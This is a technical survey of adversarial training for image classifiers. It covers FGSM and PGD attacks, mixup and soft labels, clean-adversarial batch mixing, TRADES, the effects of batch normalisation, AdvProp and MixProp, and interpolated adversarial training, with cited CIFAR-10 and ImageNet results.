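# Mixup, Soft Labels and Clean-Batch Mixing in Adversarial Training

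## What adversarial training costs and what the mixing schemes change

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool. Researchers apply it mostly to image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one, often with high confidence. Adversarial training generates such altered pictures throughout training and fits the network to their correct labels. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Several research groups have tried to recover some of that accuracy with mixing schemes, which put unaltered pictures back into the training batch, average pictures with each other, or replace hard labels with softer ones.

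### Adversarial examples and how to find them

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ as another valid image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier labels differently.

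Work on mixing mostly measures distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The usual budget there is 8/255, which means the attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This budget is more generous than it sounds, because the attack may change all 3,072 values in an image at once.

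In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why many tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. In a linear model with weights $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $w^\top\eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sign of the matching weight, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. They claimed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same kind of perturbation to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

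Their attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

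Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. FGSM needs only one gradient, so it takes little compute. But it treats the slope at $x$ as constant out to the edge of the budget, which is often inaccurate in a deep network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

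The set $\mathcal S$ contains the allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8. The attack starts at a random point between 92 and 108, computes the gradient there, moves the pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Seven steps of 2 could move the pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. PGD-7 and PGD-20 use 7 and 20 steps.

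### The min-max objective and its price

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss for a given image. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep that worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal D$. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, and updates the weights on those.

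It isn't obvious that this should work, since PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees that the gradient at a true maximiser points downhill on the whole objective, but its assumptions fail for networks with the usual building blocks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

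Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on clean (unaltered) images. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and got a clean error of 4.43% with ordinary training and 12.32%, nearly three times as high, with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues also saw clean accuracy fall in their own wide network, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

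Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy partly because a robust classifier has to separate the boxes around points rather than just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one class for every input, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. Clean accuracy does not always fall, though. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples reduced clean error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy has persisted, and *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as an open research problem.

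### Mixup and soft labels

Mixup is a method for ordinary training, with no attack in the loop. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, wanted networks that memorise less and are less sensitive to adversarial examples. They proposed to train on weighted averages of two random training examples:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ are one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weight $\lambda$ is a fresh draw from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$. (This $\alpha$ is not PGD's step size.) With $\alpha=1$, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most draws land near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

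Say the first image is a cat, the second is a truck, and the draw gives $\lambda = 0.25$. A pixel with the value 200 in the cat picture and 40 in the truck picture becomes $0.25\times200 + 0.75\times40 = 80$, and the mixed image looks like a double exposure. The label becomes 0.25 cat and 0.75 truck, with zero for the other eight classes. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping or cropping, leaves the label alone. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists the mixed label as one of the main differences between ordinary and mix-based augmentation.

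A target like this one, which spreads probability over several classes, is a soft label. With a hard label, the standard cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of the right class approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With the soft label for the cat-truck blend, the loss is $-0.25\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.75\log p_{\text{truck}}$, which is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.25 for cat and 0.75 for truck, and rises if the network is more confident than that.

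Label smoothing produces soft labels without mixing images. It gives the true class a fixed probability, say 0.9, and divides the remainder equally among the other classes, so with ten classes each wrong one gets about 0.011. In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) call mixup a variant of label smoothing. That is a fair description of the targets, but unlike a smoothed label, mixup's label matches the mix of classes in the image.

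Mixup works well on clean images. Zhang and colleagues used it to cut the CIFAR-10 test error of one wide network from 3.8% to 2.7%. They also listed robustness to adversarial examples among its benefits, but that robustness depends heavily on the attack. Lamb and colleagues trained a network with mixup and no adversarial examples. Its error was 32.63% under FGSM, compared with 56.92% for the ordinary network, but rose to 99.27% under PGD-20.

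### Why reported robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack. An attack can fail on an image because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack missed one, and robust accuracy counts both cases as correct. So a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower that bound. One adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, with the same weights and budget each time.

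Weak attacks can inflate robustness numbers, but gradient masking is a worse source of inflation because running the same attack for more steps may not help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a defence as masking its gradients when the gradient at an image is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie. An attack that follows the gradient then misses these examples, even though they exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several causes, including randomness in the defence and long chains of computation that make gradients vanish or explode.

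The simplest mechanism needs nothing exotic. Write $z_i$ for the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ for the resulting probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as Croce and Hein set it out, is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the expression is close to zero. Computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decision. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, and PGD hardly worked until they divided the scores by a constant.

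This matters for mixing because mixing also changes gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured smaller gradients at points between training images in mixup networks than in ordinary ones. Small gradients alone don't stop FGSM or PGD, which use only the gradient's sign. But a training scheme that reshapes the loss surface may also make the signs less informative, so an evaluation has to rule that out.

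Lamb and colleagues describe some basic checks for gradient masking. Attacks that use the network's gradients should do at least as well as attacks that don't. PGD with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image. Attacks that take many small steps should beat attacks that take one large step. Failing any of these checks is strong evidence of masking, but passing them all is much weaker evidence against it.

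### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning anything. It runs four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
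- **Auto-PGD on a different loss.** The difference of logits ratio is $-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$, where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant cancels out of the fraction, so inflated scores can't hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where PGD looks for the highest loss inside a fixed budget.
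- **Square Attack.** It changes the image by random search and keeps what helps, with up to 5,000 queries. It uses only the network's output scores and no gradients at all, so masking them does not block it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein proposed this set of attacks as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Brooks and colleagues call it the standard benchmark.

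AutoAttack runs the same fixed ensemble of attacks on every model, whereas an adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence affects the loss or the gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences whose developers had already performed adaptive evaluations. They found that no single strategy worked on all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

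That conclusion may be a little too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts, and tests it on 24 defences. For 10 models, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. For the rest, it was about as strong or slightly stronger. A model that scores well against AutoAttack may therefore score lower against an attack built for its defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting a few diverse attacks, each tuned to the defence, rather than many similar ones.

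### Sorting the schemes

The mixing schemes differ in whether they include clean examples in the training batch, whether they interpolate inputs (and if so, before or after the attack), and whether they soften the labels.

The order of mixing and attack determines which images PGD perturbs. If mixing comes after the attack, PGD perturbs real images and the network trains on blends of the perturbed images. If mixing comes first, PGD perturbs the blends.

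| Scheme | Clean examples in the batch? | Inputs interpolated? | Labels softened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, min-max form | No | No | No |
| Half-half loss (average of clean and adversarial loss) | Yes | No | No |
| Mixup alone | Yes, and no adversarial ones | Yes, with no attack | Yes, by the mixing weight |
| Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) | Yes, blended with each other | Yes, after the attack | Yes, by the mixing weight |
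| Mixing before or during the attack | Varies | Yes, before or during the attack | Varies |
| Adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup) | Only as one end of a line | Yes, after the attack | Yes, changing along the line |
| Label smoothing in adversarial training | Varies | No | Yes, by a fixed amount |
| Soft labels from model predictions | Varies | No | Yes, image by image |

AVmixup, the scheme of Lee and colleagues, blends an image with a point that lies in the direction of that image's own adversarial example, usually well beyond the example. It does not use a second image.

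Several rows differ from plain adversarial training in more than one column, so their gains are hard to attribute. IAT differs in all three. Lamb and colleagues gave their baseline clean examples too, so their comparison isolates mixup. (The 12.32% clean error above therefore comes from a network that did see clean images in training.) But mixup itself both blends the inputs and softens the labels. AVmixup's training points can also lie outside the budget, a difference the table has no column for. Label smoothing is the easiest to interpret, provided the baseline uses the same batch.

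Zhang and colleagues partly separated the effect of soft labels from that of blended images, in ordinary training. They interpolated only between images with the same label, which keeps every label hard, and the gains did not appear. So the gains depended either on the soft labels or on blending images from different classes, but this test can't distinguish between the two.

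## Clean and adversarial examples in the same batch

The simplest of the mixing schemes keeps clean images in training and leaves both inputs and labels alone. Each update uses a weighted sum of two losses, one on an image $x$ and one on its adversarial version $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$J_w(\theta) = (1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w\,L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

Setting $w=0$ gives ordinary training, and $w=1$ gives min-max adversarial training. The half-half loss uses $w=\tfrac12$, and IAT later applied mixup to both the clean and adversarial terms.

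### What the weight decides

In a hypothetical comparison of two trained classifiers, A misclassifies 5% of clean images and 100% of attacked ones, while B misclassifies 12% of clean images and 50% of attacked ones. If the same weights apply to these error rates, with $1-w$ on clean error and $w$ on adversarial error, A scores $5(1-w)+100w = 5+95w$ and B scores $12(1-w)+50w = 12+38w$. The scores are equal when $57w=7$, so $w\approx0.12$. Below that weight A has the lower score, although it has no robustness at all, and above it B has the lower score. At $w=0.5$, A scores 52.5 and B scores 31. In this example "half-half" favours robustness much more than the name suggests, because A's adversarial error is 50 points higher than B's while its clean error is only 7 points lower.

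This arithmetic uses error rates, but training minimises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. A clean image with probability 0.9 on the right class has a loss of 0.11, while an adversarial image with probability 0.01 on the right class has a loss of 4.6. Even at $w=0.1$, the adversarial image contributes 0.46 to the weighted sum and the clean image about 0.09. The arithmetic also compares two finished classifiers, whereas training moves through a continuum of them, and a network with too little capacity may never reach anything like B.

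The robust error also depends on the attack. If the attack finds adversarial examples for only half the images on which A is vulnerable, A's robust error appears to be 50%, and A scores at least as well as B at every weight. Training with a weak attack can therefore favor a network that only appears robust, as happened in some of the early work.

### Early mixed batches and label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the weighted objective with FGSM as the attack. They set the weight to 0.5 and tried no other value because their first guess worked well enough. On MNIST, they enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Five runs of that network averaged 0.782% clean error, compared with 1.14% for the same larger network without adversarial training. Error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.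 Training with random noise of the same size instead left FGSM error at 86% or higher, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced some of the clean images in each batch of $m$ with adversarial versions, so that the clean and adversarial parts showed different pictures. With $k$ adversarial images and a relative weight $\lambda$, their loss was

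$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda\sum_{\text{adv}} L\Big)$$

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used batches of $m=32$ images, of which $k=16$ were adversarial, and weighted the loss on each adversarial image by $\lambda=0.3$ relative to a clean one. The adversarial images therefore had $4.8/20.8$, or about 0.23, of the total weight, even though they made up half the batch. The paper also drew a new perturbation size for each image, because networks trained on one fixed size became robust only to that size.

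They also varied $k$. The table gives their results under a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The implied weights come from the formula, assuming $\lambda$ stayed at 0.3.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Implied $w$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
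| 8 | 0.09 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.47 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch gave most of the gain in robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and using more than sixteen added almost nothing. However, the network had learned to resist only one-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same kind of attack in many small steps, a network trained with the default mixture classified 1.5% of images correctly at the same budget, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. They also tried training on iterative attacks, but this did not improve robustness. Their table therefore doesn't show which ratio is best against a strong attack.

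The same experiments revealed label leaking. A network trained on FGSM examples scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label and changes the image in a simple, predictable way in one step, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. They define a label as leaked when the network classifies an adversarial image correctly if the attack used the true label, but incorrectly if it did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the true label and with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied.

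Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because the effect was small there. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the earlier MNIST classifier and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, so leaking accounts for less than one percentage point of its accuracy under FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same overfitting when they trained on FGSM examples with a large budget. Their networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Their own method both replaced FGSM with PGD and dropped the clean images. In theory, the clean term is redundant because the allowed perturbations include no perturbation at all. The worst-case loss is therefore never below the clean loss, so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. That bound can be loose, though, which is consistent with the clean accuracy they lost on CIFAR-10.

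### How TRADES differs

TRADES is easy to confuse with the half-half loss, because it also adds a clean term to an adversarial one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the clean error. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary. For the two hypothetical classifiers, A's robust error of 100% splits into 5% natural and 95% boundary error, and B's 50% splits into 12% and 38%. The same numbers appear in the scores $5+95w$ and $12+38w$ because $(1-w)\mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + w\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + w\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$.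 When measured in errors, the two methods therefore trade off the same quantities.

They part ways in the losses that stand in for those errors. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the TRADES robustness term as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For a single image, the whole loss is

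$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. The label appears only in the first term. The second ties the prediction on the perturbed image to the prediction on the clean one, and the attack looks for the perturbation that separates those two predictions most.

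Suppose the network gives a clean cat picture a probability of 0.6 for cat, and no allowed perturbation changes any of its probabilities. The second term of TRADES, the robustness term, is then zero. The half-half loss still counts $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ for the adversarial copy and keeps pushing the probability of cat upwards. If the network instead classifies the clean picture as a dog, and perturbations still don't change its probabilities, the robustness term is again zero. Only the clean term of TRADES then corrects the mistake, whereas the half-half loss corrects it on both the clean and the adversarial copy.

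Neither loss can remove a trade-off that comes from the data. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error, and no classifier has a lower robust error. If robust error has weight $w$ and clean error has weight $1-w$, the weighted errors of the two classifiers are $w$ and 0.5, which are equal under half-half weighting.

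### Why batch normalisation gets in the way

The weighted objective treats the network as one function that handles clean and adversarial images alike. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, complicates this. It rescales each channel of the network's activations. During training, it subtracts the current batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. At test time there may be no batch, so it uses running averages of both from training.

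Suppose that in one channel the clean images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversarial images have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. An equal mixture has mean 1 and variance 3.5, so the batch normalisation layer subtracts 1 and divides by about 1.87. The clean activations then have mean −0.53 and standard deviation 0.53, and the adversarial ones have mean 0.53 and standard deviation 1.07. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that normalisation is meant to produce. Later layers might adapt to the mismatch, so an experiment is needed to measure how much damage it does.

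Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, ran that experiment on ImageNet with ResNet-152. They trained against PGD with 30 steps and tested with 2,000 steps, at a budget of 16/255. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen class, which is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any wrong class, so the results are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

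The network reached 20.9% robust accuracy when trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille then kept the adversarial images and removed the clean ones in steps of 20%. Robust accuracy was highest, at 39.2%, when no clean images remained. This 18-point gap is surprising if clean images, the easier half of the task, only compete for capacity.

They suspected batch normalisation and tested this in two ways. In the first, the network had separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images but shared all other layers. In the second, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes clean and adversarial images.

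| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, shared | – | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, separate; adversarial set at test time | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, separate; clean set at test time | 79.3% | – |
| Clean and adversarial | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

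Either change restored nearly all the lost robustness, which is good evidence that the shared statistics caused the loss. The 79.3% clean accuracy and 38.3% robust accuracy in the third and fourth rows require different sets of layers, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that the network has no indication at test time of whether an image is clean or adversarial, so the two figures should not be read as the results of one network. With the adversarial set fixed, including clean images in the batch raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robustness by about one. The group normalisation result looks better, with a five-point gain in clean accuracy and almost no loss of robustness, but that row changes the normalisation as well as the batch, so the clean images may not account for the whole gain.

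Xie and Yuille also compared the two sets of statistics in 20 randomly chosen channels of one block. The adversarial images had larger running means and variances, even though both kinds of image passed through the same filters. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* shows a similar difference between two ImageNet networks, one trained only on clean images and one only on adversarial images. That comparison is weaker because the two networks also have different filters.

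A further test suggests that much of the clean accuracy gap comes from normalisation. Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images, froze everything except the normalisation layers, and tuned those on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, about two thirds of the way to the 78.9% of an ordinary network. In the reverse test, a network trained on clean images had its normalisation layers tuned on adversarial images and scored 0% under PGD-2000.

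Networks trained on mixed batches with shared statistics were also more sensitive to the number of steps in the training attack. When Xie and Yuille cut it from 30 to 5, the adversarial-only network lost 3.3 points of robust accuracy and the mixed one lost practically all of its robust accuracy. A short test attack can hide this kind of failure. They found it in adversarial logit pairing, a variant that adds a penalty for differences between the network's scores on clean and adversarial versions of an image. Two such networks, which differed only in the number of training attack steps, scored 47.3% and 48.8% under PGD-10 but 3.3% and 23.0% under PGD-2000.

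It is less clear how far this applies to CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with shared batch normalisation still produced robust models on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, and they cite earlier work that found the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler images narrow the gap between clean and adversarial statistics. The half-half loss on CIFAR-10 may therefore be less affected, though a test with AutoAttack, covered later, is better evidence than this analogy.

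### Separate normalisation for clean accuracy

If clean accuracy is the only aim, the network can simply use the clean set of normalisation layers. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdvProp, a method based on this choice. For each clean batch, AdvProp generates adversarial versions using the auxiliary (adversarial) normalisation layers. The clean batch then passes through the main layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones, and the sum of the two losses is used to update the shared weights. After training, the network runs with the main layers only.

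Adversarial examples here serve as extra training data, and the perturbations are small, mostly 1 to 4 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 76.7% with ordinary training, 73.5% with mixed batches and shared normalisation, and 77.1% with AdvProp, which normalises clean and adversarial examples separately. The three larger ResNets showed the same pattern.

EfficientNets, a more accurate family of networks, depended less on separate normalisation. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest of the original family, from 84.5% to 85.2%, but mixed training with shared normalisation reached 85.1%. Xie and colleagues think that larger networks are better at handling both kinds of image with one set of statistics. Switching a trained AdvProp network from its main layers to its auxiliary ones lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 in B7,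 which fits that explanation. Size cannot be the only factor, because even ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with shared normalisation.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on photographs with blur, noise and other common corruptions, on unusually difficult natural photographs, and on pictures with altered textures. EfficientNet-B7 improved on all three, and its accuracy on the difficult photographs rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. Xie and colleagues did not present AdvProp as a defence, and none of these tests involves an attacker who searches for the network's mistakes, so we can infer little from them about robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. The main normalisation layers are also not the ones with which Xie and Yuille obtained their robust results.

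AdvProp takes a lot of compute because it runs PGD throughout training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that simply cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs badly damaged its accuracy, so it looked for ways to generate the adversarial examples with less compute. *MixProp* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) replaced the adversarial examples with mixup images, which go through the auxiliary normalisation layers while clean images go through the main ones. One epoch for ResNet-18 took 198 seconds with MixProp, 285 with AdvProp using a one-step attack, and 163 with ordinary training.

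They measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Data and network | Ordinary | Mixup | AdvProp | MixProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Preact-ResNet-18 | 75.68% | 77.54% | 75.06% | 78.05% |
| CIFAR-100, Preact-ResNet-50 | 77.08% | 78.62% | 76.70% | 79.74% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 83.40% | 84.10% | 83.76% | 84.58% |
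| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 84.84% | 84.92% | 86.18% | 85.64% |

MixProp beat AdvProp in three of the four cases and lost in the fourth. On CIFAR-100, AdvProp did worse than ordinary training, so its ImageNet gains may not transfer to small images. Plain mixup is a more informative comparison. It accounts for more than half of MixProp's gain in the first three rows, and the remaining 0.5 to 1.1 points may not all come from separate normalisation, because MixProp processes a clean batch and a mixup batch at each step, while the mixup baseline processes one batch with half its images mixed.

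Zhang, Feng and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy on distorted images, measured with the same corruption and texture tests and no adversarial attack. MixProp doesn't train on adversarial examples either, so its gains in clean accuracy are not evidence that a network can stay resistant to PGD when trained on mixed images.

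## Interpolated adversarial training

Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) applies mixup to both parts of the half-half loss. Lamb and colleagues designed it to recover clean accuracy while keeping the robustness of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, IAT roughly halved a wide network's clean error without changing its error under PGD-20. But when they later ran AutoAttack, IAT was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

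### The algorithm

Each update starts from a batch of 64 images with their usual hard labels and has four steps:

1. Mix the clean images with each other and compute the loss on the blends, $\mathcal L_c$.
2. Run PGD on each of the original, unmixed images to produce an adversarial version.
3. Mix the adversarial images with each other and compute the loss on these blends, $\mathcal L_a$.
4. Average the two losses, $\mathcal L = (\mathcal L_c + \mathcal L_a)/2$, and update the weights.

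Suppose PGD has turned $x_i$ and $x_j$ into $x_i'$ and $x_j'$. In step 3, this pair contributes

$$\tilde x' = \lambda x_i' + (1-\lambda)x_j', \qquad \lambda L(\theta, \tilde x', y_i) + (1-\lambda)L(\theta,\tilde x', y_j)$$

The second expression is a weighted sum of two ordinary losses, while the original form of mixup has one loss with a mixed label. The two are identical for cross-entropy because it is linear in the label.

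Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) mixes examples after attacking them. For example, PGD perturbs a cat picture with the label "cat" and, separately, a truck picture with the label "truck", as in plain adversarial training. The algorithm then blends the two results and never attacks the blend. Mixing takes almost no compute, while PGD with seven steps needs seven gradient computations per batch, so IAT takes about as long as adversarial training without mixup.

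Lamb and colleagues also tried manifold mixup in place of mixup. Verma, Lamb and colleagues introduced this method in *Manifold Mixup* to make networks less confident on blends of their hidden activations. In IAT, each update mixes at one of three places, chosen at random: the input, the output of the first residual block (a group of layers), or the output of the second. To mix at a hidden layer, the network processes the two images separately up to that layer, averages their activations with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and passes the average through the remaining layers. Mixing at the input is ordinary mixup. The labels mix in the same way in every case, and PGD still attacks the unmixed images beforehand.

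The two versions also draw $\lambda$ from different distributions. Lamb and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for mixup, which makes every weight equally likely, and $\alpha=2$ for manifold mixup, which makes more even blends likelier. About 69% of draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75 with $\alpha=2$, compared with 50% with $\alpha=1$.

### How mixing weakens the perturbation

Take an attacked cat picture and an attacked truck picture with $\lambda=0.7$. The label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. If PGD added $\delta_i$ to the cat picture and $\delta_j$ to the truck picture, the blend equals the blend of the two clean pictures plus

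$$0.7\,\delta_i + 0.3\,\delta_j$$

If PGD pushed a pixel to the edge of the budget in both pictures, the blend keeps the full $\epsilon$ when the two changes have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, $0.7\epsilon - 0.3\epsilon = 0.4\epsilon$ remains, which is 3.2 levels instead of 8. These values are calculated, since Lamb and colleagues did not report the size of the perturbations in their blends.

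For other weights, the perturbation that remains at a pixel where the two signs are opposite has size $|2\lambda-1|\,\epsilon$, so an even blend cancels it completely. If the signs in two unrelated pictures agree half the time, the average remaining size is $0.7\epsilon$ at $\lambda=0.7$ and $0.75\epsilon$ over all the weights that mixup draws. For manifold mixup, the average is about $0.69\epsilon$ when it mixes pixels. This calculation doesn't apply when it mixes a hidden layer, because the activations are not a linear function of the pixels.

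Besides its size, the mixed perturbation's direction may also be wrong. PGD chose $\delta_i$ to raise the loss on the cat picture and $\delta_j$ to raise the loss on the truck picture, but the gradient at the blend may point in a different direction. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) criticise IAT on these grounds in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*. They argue that attacking each image separately limits the search to the area around the original images, so it misses the worst-case points between them.

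Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, describe the same shrinkage at test time. Their method mixes each input image with clean images before the network classifies it. This reduces an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ in the input to $\lambda\delta$, because the clean images add no perturbation. Pang and colleagues consider this a benefit because it weakens the attack. In IAT the mixing happens during training, so it weakens the examples from which the network is supposed to learn robustness.

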